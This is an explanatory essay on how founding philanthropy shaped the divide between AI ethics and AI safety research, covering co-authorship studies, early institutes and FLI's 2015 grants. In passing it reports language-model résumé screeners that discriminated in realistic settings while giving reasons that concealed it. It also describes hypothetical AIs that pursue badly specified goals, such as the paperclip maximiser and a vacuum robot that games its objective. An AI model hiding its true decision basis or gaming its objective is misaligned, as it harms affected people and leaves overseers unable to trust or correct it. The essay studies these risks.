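# How founding philanthropy shaped the split between the AI ethics and AI safety agendas

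## What are the AI ethics and AI safety agendas, and how separate are they?

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy that deal with the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics study fairness, accountability, transparency and power in AI systems that are already in use. People in AI safety try to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with very capable systems. Both became formal areas of research from the mid-2010s, as Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues recount in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). In the same years, private donors made the first large grants to each field. Some feared a catastrophe from future systems, and others objected to injustice and unaccountable power in existing ones. Researchers have since measured how far apart the two fields are, but those measurements alone don't show whether the donors' money drove them apart.

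The boundary between the fields is loose. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), a book chapter, describes both terms as fuzzy and overlapping. It roughly assigns the gradual, local effects of present-day AI to ethics, and more of the transformative effects of future AI, including existential risk, to safety. But *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found a great deal of safety research on practical faults in current systems, and warns against treating the field as only about extinction. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some people count "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values or intentions, as a third camp, while others count it as part of ethics or safety.

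### One hiring system, two sets of questions

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models on reading résumés and deciding who gets a phone interview. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to paired résumés, some under names that suggest a Black or a White applicant, others under male or female names. The race test alone used 24,024 paired postings per model. Models that favoured Black-coded names also tended to favour female-coded ones, and the one model that favoured White-coded names also favoured male-coded ones.

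To a researcher in AI ethics, unequal treatment of this kind is the harm itself, and the victims are the applicants who lose interviews because of it. The researcher would also ask whether applicants knew that a model was reading their résumés, whether they can contest a rejection, whether the employer or the software vendor has to answer for it, and whether the employer should be using the system at all. Evidence comes from audits and from the people affected. The remedies go well beyond the software and include giving those people a say in the design, changing how the employer works, or regulating the use.

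A safety researcher would ask why the same system does something its operators did not want. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) gives an example. Existing anti-bias instructions worked in simple tests, but racial and gender gaps in interview rates appeared when the researchers added realistic context, such as the name of an actual company. The models also wrote out reasons for their decisions. Neither a keyword search nor an automated reading by a frontier model found any that mentioned race or gender, so an operator who relied on those reasons would have seen nothing wrong.

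That is a familiar worry in AI safety, where researchers fear that a system will behave well in tests, behave differently in use, and give an explanation that hides the difference. People then cannot tell what the system is doing or correct it. With a résumé screener the damage is limited, but a far more capable system with the same faults could injure people on a large scale or, in the extreme case, harm humanity as a whole. The evidence is mostly about the model, such as test scores, deliberate attacks and inspection of its inner workings, and the remedies are mostly technical. The résumé study belongs partly to both agendas, since it used interpretability, the study of a model's internals and a favourite tool of safety researchers, to reduce discrimination.

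*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the contrast between the two agendas as one between control and justice. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social arrangements that carry old inequalities into the software, and ask whose values the objective represented.

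Critics of AI safety argue that attention to unlikely but enormous risks diverts talent and money from people AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. Critics of AI ethics object that engineers cannot easily turn a call for justice or inclusion into something they can build and test. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* attributes the dispute to a belief that the two fields share a fixed pool of attention and resources, and argues that this belief comes mostly from misunderstanding.

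### The evidence each field uses

Published work bears out much of this contrast. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Some 78% of the ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 11% of the safety abstracts. Methods and evidence differ as well. A paper can use more than one kind:

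| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers study people, audits and systems in use far more often than safety researchers do, but such studies are a minority even in ethics, and two papers in three rely on automated metrics. Only 28 safety papers cover the subjects that dominate public warnings, which are controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Silva and Oduro counted only the main programmes of conferences, and much safety work appears elsewhere, so the true share is probably higher.

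Silva and Oduro argue that under this definition of safety, some people's suffering counts as catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because the sorting rules classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. The figures on harm to people are more reliable, because the models coded mentions of harm separately from the field label.

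### What funders do to a field

If the dispute is partly about resources, funders matter. Founding philanthropy means the first large private grants to a field, made before it has journals, jobs or public money of its own. These grants often fund field-building, which means supporting the people, conferences, centres and careers that sustain a subject rather than a single result. Much of the money may pass through an anchor institution. This is an established body, usually a university centre, that receives core funding and hosts or steers a wider programme. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab were the anchor institutions for one of the early ethics funds.

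A funder's framing is its stated definition of the problem, which determines what work it considers relevant. In the résumé screener example, a foundation that frames the problem as discrimination will look for auditors and civil-rights lawyers, while one that frames it as operators losing control of their software will look for machine-learning laboratories. Both may believe they are funding work on the dangers of AI, though their grantees may never meet.

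### Measuring the gap

Roytburg and Miller made the most detailed attempt to measure how rarely such people work together. They had no outside funding, according to the published version of their study. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on general machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, fairness and trustworthy systems.

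The researchers drew up 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. When they tested the lists on papers they had labelled by hand, many irrelevant ones got through, so they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, discard papers whose main subject was neither field. In their instructions to the model, they used a study of gender bias in hiring algorithms as the typical ethics paper. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two human annotators checked a sample of 120 of the model's decisions, and they agreed with each other on 111 and with the model about as often.

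Each paper's score was the number of safety terms it matched divided by the total number of terms it matched. Papers that scored one counted as pure safety, those that scored zero as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. Each author's score was calculated the same way, using all their papers combined.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers with members of their own group. In their co-authorship network, where a link joins any two researchers who have written a paper together, 83.1% of links join members of the same group. This share, a measure of homophily, is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone.

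If the same people had picked co-authors without regard to field, about 51% of links would still have joined members of the same group, so the actual share is well above chance whichever way one reads these numbers. But the 83.1% is less solid than it looks, because many of the researchers had used the vocabulary of both fields. To keep the network manageable, Roytburg and Miller included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 2,328 of them (51%) had such mixed profiles. This fits the objection that *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes in its title.

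Roytburg and Miller do not say how they classified those people in the calculation. If safety authors have 100 links among themselves, and these are 73.5% of all their links, they have about 36 more with ethics authors. If those 36 are the 31.8% of ethics authors' links that leave their group, ethics authors have about 77 links among themselves. In total, 177 of the 213 links, or 83.1%, stay inside a group. These figures fit together with only two groups, leaving no room for a mixed one. But an author with only safety papers and an author with only ethics papers cannot have written a paper together, because it would appear in both their records. So Roytburg and Miller must have counted at least some mixed authors as safety or ethics authors.

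Roytburg and Miller's method also creates some of the separation it measures. Co-authors share papers, and therefore keywords, so they are more likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling removes this link between co-authorship and labels, so the test cannot correct for it.

The word lists count "transparency" as an ethics term but "interpretability" and "explainability" as safety terms, so two papers about why a model rejected a job applicant could be classified on opposite sides because of word choice. The lists could also make the fields look less separate than they are. The safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation", and a fairness paper that used one of them would look mixed.

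Much depends on how safety is defined. Silva and Oduro re-sorted 4,317 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified, using a narrower definition of safety that centres on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. They kept 81.1% of the ethics papers in ethics, but only 27.3% of the safety papers met their definition. Most of the other safety papers went to general machine learning or to the reliability of ordinary models. The 83.1% therefore describes the separation between ethics research and a broad range of technical work on dependable AI. The people whom the early safety donors had in mind do only part of that work.

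Roytburg and Miller's other well-known finding is that the connection between the fields is fragile. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table behind the claim ranks authors rather than papers. It shows that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random, the same 5% still lie on 86.4% of the paths. A few prolific people hold most scientific networks together, and this network would depend on them even if it had no division between safety and ethics.

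Much the same pattern appears within AI safety. *What holds AI safety together*, an undated post by social science doctoral students on the forum LessWrong, maps the 1,815 people who wrote 200 hand-picked safety papers. People with more than one affiliation make up less than a tenth of the network but over 60% of its most central quarter. The students describe safety more as a "trading zone" between universities, companies and non-profits than as a unified field.

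The evidence that the two fields are far apart is also weaker than the headline result suggests. Within five steps through shared co-authors, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% if the field labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for within-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

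The evidence still supports a moderate separation between the fields. People in the two fields write papers together much less often than chance would predict, but a large middle group has worked with the ideas of both. The data start in 2020, five years after the first large grants, so they cannot show whether donors created the gap or their funding only maintained an older one. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, papers posted online before or without peer review, which safety researchers rely on heavily.

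### Other measurements

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of papers rather than who coauthored them. It compares 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, with 1,780 safety papers, some of them preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and how far it combines the two fields' ideas, and 95.4% of the papers scored low on both. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

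This is the starkest figure anyone has produced, but it comes without a comparison to other neighbouring specialities. A paper on a new fairness measure has little reason to discuss loss of control, and the figure might well be the same for two specialities with no quarrel between them. The choice of papers also raises the figure, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers only from specialised conferences. In Silva and Oduro's count, 66% of ethics papers appeared at the big general conferences, as did 97% of safety papers.

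The small remainder of 163 papers falls into three groups. In 72, both kinds of concern appear side by side without any examination of the other field's position, 59 try to join the two, and 32 attack the other field's framing outright. Of those 32, 26 came from ethics. The fields overlap most directly on which human values a system should follow and how to train it to follow them. They hardly overlap on technical robustness, which none of the 59 papers that try to join the two addresses.

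Surveys make the gap look narrower. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Of the 93, 77 identified with more than one research area, though the options were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative, not safety and ethics. Respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on the seriousness of four risks, including biased decisions and human extinction. They differed more over method. Technical researchers gave less weight to studies of people than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines the least. Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so the sample probably overrepresents researchers who are friendly to both fields.

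In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from one (strong disagreement) to five. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above three. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey compared safety researchers with other AI experts, so it is only indirect evidence about AI ethics.

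These studies mention money mostly as a factor they did not measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not analyse funding but allow that it may be among the main causes of open hostility. A governance researcher with more than ten years in the field told Bo and colleagues that even the joint conference still reflected safety more than ethics, because "the safety groups have money and presence". *Measuring the Machine* accepts that financial interests contribute to the divide but considers it simplistic to explain it by those interests and competition alone.

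## How far apart were the two agendas before the large grants began?

The two agendas already had different people, backers and questions by January 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research after a conference in Puerto Rico. However, some prominent computer scientists were trying to study both sets of problems together. The evidence comes from the histories of a few small institutions, their donors and their early papers.

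### The safety institutes and their donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its official mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded the institute, recounts that for several years the staff mainly wrote for the public, tried to persuade intellectuals and helped run a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned mainly to technical research, most of it closer to mathematical logic than to machine learning.

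MIRI depended on a few rich donors. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), staff put spending at about $500,000 a year. Income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, of which $250,000 came from Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1.6 million from the Thiel Foundation and about the same from Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, though Tallinn's total includes gifts made after 2015.

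Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom heard that James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist, planned to fund research on the future at the university, and made his case to the development office. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) puts Martin's initial funding and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. Martin's school at Oxford provided another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. From 2013, the reinsurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on the danger that insurers all rely on the same flawed models.

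FHI's first major project, carried out with European Union funding, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg cared about enhancement anyway, but Sandberg also quotes a complaint that a shortage of private donors forced researchers to chase academic grants and do work they considered less important. FHI did not turn to AI until around 2011, when it held its first conference on the subject and hired the first of two technical safety researchers.

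Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky came together through the Extropians, not through their donors. The Extropians were an online group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Bostrom was writing about existential risk by 2001, four years before Martin's gift. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened at Cambridge in 2012, grew out of the same circle. Tallinn founded it with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees and provided seed money. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director.

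Budgets were very small at this stage. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each. Open Philanthropy later put MIRI's 2015 spending at $1.65 million. Musk's gift was about four or five times what the two institutes together spent in a year, depending on which figure is used for MIRI.

### A poor reception

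In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-head of GiveWell and later of Open Philanthropy, explained on the forum LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. He summarised the institute's argument that a machine far more intelligent than people might appear within 20 to 100 years, and that nobody would be able to stop it from maximising whatever goal it had. The institute believed that a goal chosen without great care would lead to disaster, because the things people value are a tiny subset of all possible goals, so somebody had to work out beforehand how to specify a safe one.

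Karnofsky replied that even if a hundred experts had approved the goal, he would put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could have tested the theory first. He also questioned whether such a machine needed to act on goals at all. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, and a vastly more capable program might do the same and leave the decision to people. He thought the institute would probably serve its mission better with less money, but he considered reducing existential risk a promising area for philanthropy.

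Bostrom made the fullest case for worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), which began as a chapter of a book on existential risks. He argued that AI might advance quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that such a system could cause human extinction if its goal were badly chosen. In his best-known example, an AI that runs a paperclip factory turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclips. The AI could understand what people want and still do this, because it pursues the badly chosen goal they gave it.

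Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, but many computer scientists were unimpressed. GiveWell reports that the mainstream field had paid little attention to these risks before 2015. GiveWell treated a discussion of the book on Edge.org as representative of the case against it. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, thought many of the critics had missed the point by attacking the idea of conscious machines with hostile emotions and ignoring the danger of a machine that faithfully pursues a bad objective. GiveWell agreed, though it had thought the subject worth investigating before it looked for critics.

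In Open Philanthropy's judgment, MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had also often made AI researchers more dismissive, or afraid to work on the problem in case colleagues associated them with MIRI. But the isolation was only partial. Demis Hassabis of the new AI company DeepMind spoke at FHI's 2011 conference, and Russell gave the keynote at another Oxford conference that FHI hosted in 2013.

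### From computer ethics to fairness research

The ethics side had no founder or founding date. Both agendas can trace ideas to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who created cybernetics, and his 1960 article on the moral consequences of automation. Historians of computer ethics count him among the field's pioneers, and Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe cited the article in 2016 when discussing the danger of giving a powerful machine the wrong objective.

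By the 1980s philosophers were teaching computer ethics. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor wrote that the field's typical problem is a "policy vacuum", which arises when computers let people do new things that no rules cover. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum came closer to present-day AI ethics in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They studied 17 systems and called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people in favour of others. Such bias can come from society, from a technical limitation, or from use in a setting the designers did not foresee. One of their cases was airline reservation software that ranked flights in favour of the airlines behind it, which mattered because travel agents at the time seldom looked past the first screen.

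Computer scientists then tried to make fairness something they could prove. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues required a system to treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) be how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x. The system is fair if, for every pair of people,

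D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two job applicants differ by 0.1, for example, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. Within that limit the system can do whatever best serves its owner. Hiding race from the system does not make it fair, because other data, such as an address, can reveal race. Everything then depends on who decides how similar two people are, and Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator could set the measure or a civil-rights organisation could propose one.

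The problem resembles that of Bostrom's paperclip factory, since in both cases a system pursues its objective at the expense of whatever the objective leaves out. But Dwork and colleagues were writing about lenders and advertisers that already existed, and they proposed a constraint that an engineer could write down.

Dwork worked at Microsoft Research, and her co-authors either worked there too or did part of the work while visiting, so corporate money supported fairness research from early on. In December 2014 Hardt and Solon Barocas, who studied the ethics of data mining, organised the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. They held it at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference, several years before fairness research had a large conference of its own.

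Microsoft also helped start the ethics side's most important new institution. The social scientist danah boyd, a researcher at the company, founded the Data & Society Research Institute in New York in 2013. Data & Society lists only Microsoft and Microsoft Research as its funders for that year. Twelve more joined in 2014, including the Ford, MacArthur, Sloan and Gates foundations and the US National Science Foundation.

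The MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* records two grants to the institute from 2014. One was $875,000 over three and a half years for work on privacy and trust in digital learning. The other was $400,000 over two years and four months for a study of "intelligent systems", software that makes judgments in place of human managers in fields such as medicine and finance. Together they come to about $420,000 a year from a single foundation, not far below the Singularity Institute's total spending in 2011. Both sides had money before 2015, so whatever separated them then was not a complete lack of funding for ethics.

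The new institute rarely described its subject as AI. When it advertised for its first fellows, Boing Boing's *NYC think-tank devoted to critical analysis of Big Data seeks fellows* (2013) presented it as a centre for the critical study of big data. The Sloan Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* grant likewise paid for a workshop on the social, cultural and ethical dimensions of big data. Safety researchers, meanwhile, were writing about AI that nobody had built. At the end of 2014 the two sides looked roughly like this:

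| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| People | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg, Tallinn | Friedman, Nissenbaum, Dwork, Barocas, boyd |
| Disciplines | Philosophy, mathematics, some computer science | Computer science, social science, philosophy, law |
| Venues | Blogs, books, the institutes' own conferences | Computing journals and conferences, a NIPS workshop |
| Donors | Martin, Thiel, Tallinn, Amlin | Microsoft, then MacArthur, Ford, Sloan and others |
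| Typical question | How could people control a machine far more intelligent than they are? | Whom does this system treat unfairly, and who answers for it? |

### Attempts to study both

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, covered both kinds of concern in one study. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. One subgroup examined loss of control, another nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal use, and another ethics and law, including liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems.

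*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. But its subgroup on control also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention back to practical, shorter-term challenges. Critics in AI ethics now make a similar complaint about AI safety, but in 2009 it came from eminent computer scientists, at a time when neither agenda had a large funder.

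Selman recalls in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel found the warnings of 2009, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. AI safety would therefore probably have gained some of its later respect without the grants.

Horvitz tried again on a longer timescale. He and his wife Mary funded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, as Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015) reported. A standing committee would commission a new assessment every five years. In the founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz proposed 18 topics, which included privacy, democracy, jobs, law and warfare as well as loss of control. He expected that the harm from delays in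 putting useful AI to work would probably continue to outweigh the harms people feared.

These studies show that one programme could cover near and distant harms without much difficulty, but not that the two agendas were once united. The 25 panel members listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include nobody from MIRI or FHI, and nobody whose work on bias is described above. Discrimination, which became the central subject of AI ethics, appears neither in the panel's interim report nor among Horvitz's 18 topics. Leading AI researchers had set their own agenda, and most of the people who later shaped the other two had no part in it.

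The evidence of contact is better at Oxford. FHI developed within and alongside the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and shared its offices, and Bostrom introduced the paperclip example in a 2003 paper called *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In 2011 Martin funding also started a programme on the impacts of future technology, where Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced their famous estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. So safety researchers worked near people who studied ordinary social harm, and they thought of their own work as a kind of ethics. But they had much more contact with moral philosophers and economists than with the people auditing software for bias.

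The separation was therefore already wide by January 2015, and the large grants cannot have created most of it. There is little sign of open hostility between the two sides at that point, and the safety institutes had a more obvious quarrel with mainstream computer science than with fairness researchers, who were publishing inside it. But donors had already influenced the safety side's development. Martin, Thiel and Tallinn had kept its institutes running for years while most computer scientists ignored them, and without that support Musk would have had far fewer people to fund.

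## What did the first AI safety funders pay for, and how did they define the problem?

The first large AI safety programme covered a wider range of problems than the field later did. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit run mostly by volunteers. FLI invited proposals on jobs, privacy, legal liability and autonomous weapons, as well as on keeping control of very capable machines. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy soon became a far larger funder than FLI and defined the problem more narrowly, as the danger that future AI would cause a global catastrophe through accident or misuse.

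### From Puerto Rico to the call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder, paid for the meeting. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (FLI, 2015) lists sessions on the economics of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, whether an "intelligence explosion" is science or fiction, and law and ethics. Musk spoke about the intelligence explosion in a session with Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn. The group photograph includes James Moor, the philosopher of the "policy vacuum", but not Friedman, Nissenbaum, Dwork, Hardt, Barocas or boyd, who had led much of the early work on bias, fairness and big data.

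After the meeting, researchers published an open letter in favour of work on making AI "robust and beneficial", which people could support without accepting Bostrom's argument. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge counted more than 70 signatories by 11 January (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). They ranged from Yudkowsky and Bostrom to Horvitz and the three founders of DeepMind. By the end of the year, FLI had more than 8,600 signatures. GiveWell said it did not know how many signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI.

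Musk said he was committing $10 million because he agreed with "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

FLI also published a list of research priorities that grew out of the conference. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) put the short-term questions first. They asked which jobs machines would take, who is liable for harm caused by an autonomous car, whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work, and what happens to privacy when software can interpret camera footage and email. They also warned that automation might widen inequality along lines of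 race, class and gender, though they meant income inequality, not biased decisions by software.

Russell and colleagues divided the work for computer scientists into four parts. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Validity concerns whether meeting the specification leads to the behaviour people want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. Security keeps attackers out, and control lets people correct a system once it is running. The long-term priorities cover the same themes for machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They argued that a non-negligible chance of such machines was enough to justify a modest research effort, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

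On 22 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued a request for proposals (RFP), inviting applicants to compete for grants. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists privacy, labour markets, liability and weapons among the sample topics. FLI expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. But it gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", and it wanted to pay for research too long-term or speculative for the usual sources. It wrote that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation or a company's research budget, so a study of bias in existing lending software could have been eligible and still scored badly.

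The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave applicants until 1 March to send a short proposal. Nearly 300 applied, asking for $105 million in all. FLI's reviewers invited some of them to submit full proposals by 17 May, a panel of experts met in late June, and FLI announced 37 awards on 1 July. Musk had set aside $6 million for this round, and Open Philanthropy's grant brought the budget to about $7 million. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives a total of $7.1 million, but the awards in its list add up to $6.7 million.

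### What the 37 awards paid for

The titles and project summaries are enough to sort the awards roughly by subject. A few, such as Michael Wellman's study of AI threats to the financial system, would fit under more than one heading.

| Subject | Awards | Sum | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving AI systems human values and acceptable goals | 12 | $1.95 million | 29.0% |
| Reliable, secure and explainable systems | 11 | $1.86 million | 27.7% |
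| Strategy and forecasting for advanced AI | 5 | $1.79 million | 26.8% |
| Law, work, finance, weapons and professional ethics | 6 | $0.72 million | 10.8% |
| Workshops and training | 3 | $0.38 million | 5.7% |

Stuart Russell received $342,727 for work on aligning machines with human values, the largest sum for a single project. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to study how a program could infer people's preferences from their choices. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* explains that existing methods assumed people always choose what is best for them. A program that watched somebody procrastinate would infer that the person preferred the delay, so Evans planned a method that accounts for human weaknesses. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI addressed a more distant problem. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes a plan to build toy models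 of an agent that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals.

The work on reliability was closer to ordinary computer science. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, received $200,000 to develop systems that detect situations their designers never anticipated and act cautiously or ask a person for help. This ability would be useful in a self-driving car as well as in a superintelligence. Silva and Oduro later excluded much research of this kind from their narrower definition of safety.

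One award accounts for most of the money in strategy and forecasting. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports that Bostrom received $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy, which his institute shared with CSER. The awards for law, work and weapons were much smaller. Peter Asaro studied who is responsible when an autonomous system breaks the law or causes harm, Heather Roff studied human control over weapons, and Moshe Vardi planned a summit in Washington on AI and jobs.

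Technical research received 57% of the money, compared with the roughly half FLI had expected, while workshops and training received far less than the 15% expected for education. No funded project's title mentions privacy or discrimination. The funders kept rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether researchers on those subjects were turned down or never applied. FLI was open to proposals on part of the ethics agenda but had not sought out the people who worked on it.

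### What Open Philanthropy thought went wrong

Open Philanthropy's staff followed the competition from the start and decided that $6 million would not cover all the good proposals. In May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives field-building as a main reason for the extra money. The competition was the first formal call to fund mainstream academics to work on AI safety, and strong applicants rejected for lack of money might have given up on the subject.

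The foundation was pleased with the panel's decisions, but it found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI had led it to expect. It attributed this partly to FLI being both its partner and a fundraiser asking it for money. Some applicants also did not know what research was eligible. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which lowered budgets so much that some researchers wondered whether a long application was worth the effort.

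Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the awards under-represented deep learning, the training of large neural networks that had produced most of the recent advances in AI. Only one of the 37 titles, Fuxin Li's "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong", clearly refers to it. This was a serious gap for a programme about the future of AI, and Open Philanthropy soon based its own forecasts heavily on progress in deep learning.

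Another problem was that Musk had restricted his money to $2 million a year for three years, so FLI could not spend all of it if it chose any one-year or two-year projects. Howie Lempel, who managed the grant for Open Philanthropy, helped redesign about ten budgets to fit the yearly limit.

Open Philanthropy looked at the results again a year and a half after the projects started. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, and six of those eight seemed to be going fairly well. But many three-year projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation expected one graduate student to cost. The foundation had also become more worried that researchers would describe the work they were doing anyway as AI safety. Lempel thought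 the project had been a good use of money but was less sure that it had been a good use of time.

The same review shows the foundation's interests narrowing. Open Philanthropy judged that it would probably not have funded the programme's six policy and strategy projects itself, though it had not evaluated them in depth. It later gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to help run a new call for proposals, this time for technical research only.

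### How Open Philanthropy ranked the risks

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others do) and tractability (whether money can help). It placed AI in its programme on global catastrophic risks, those that could threaten civilisation worldwide, so a danger from AI had to be that severe to count as important.

GiveWell's introductory overview in 2015 gave most space to loss of control over AI, but GiveWell thought that the use of AI as a weapon or a means of social control might matter just as much. Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI might manage a country's military strategy and so upset nuclear deterrence. He considered this one of the most serious and least studied risks, and perhaps one of the hardest to address. GiveWell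 had not closely examined unemployment caused by AI.

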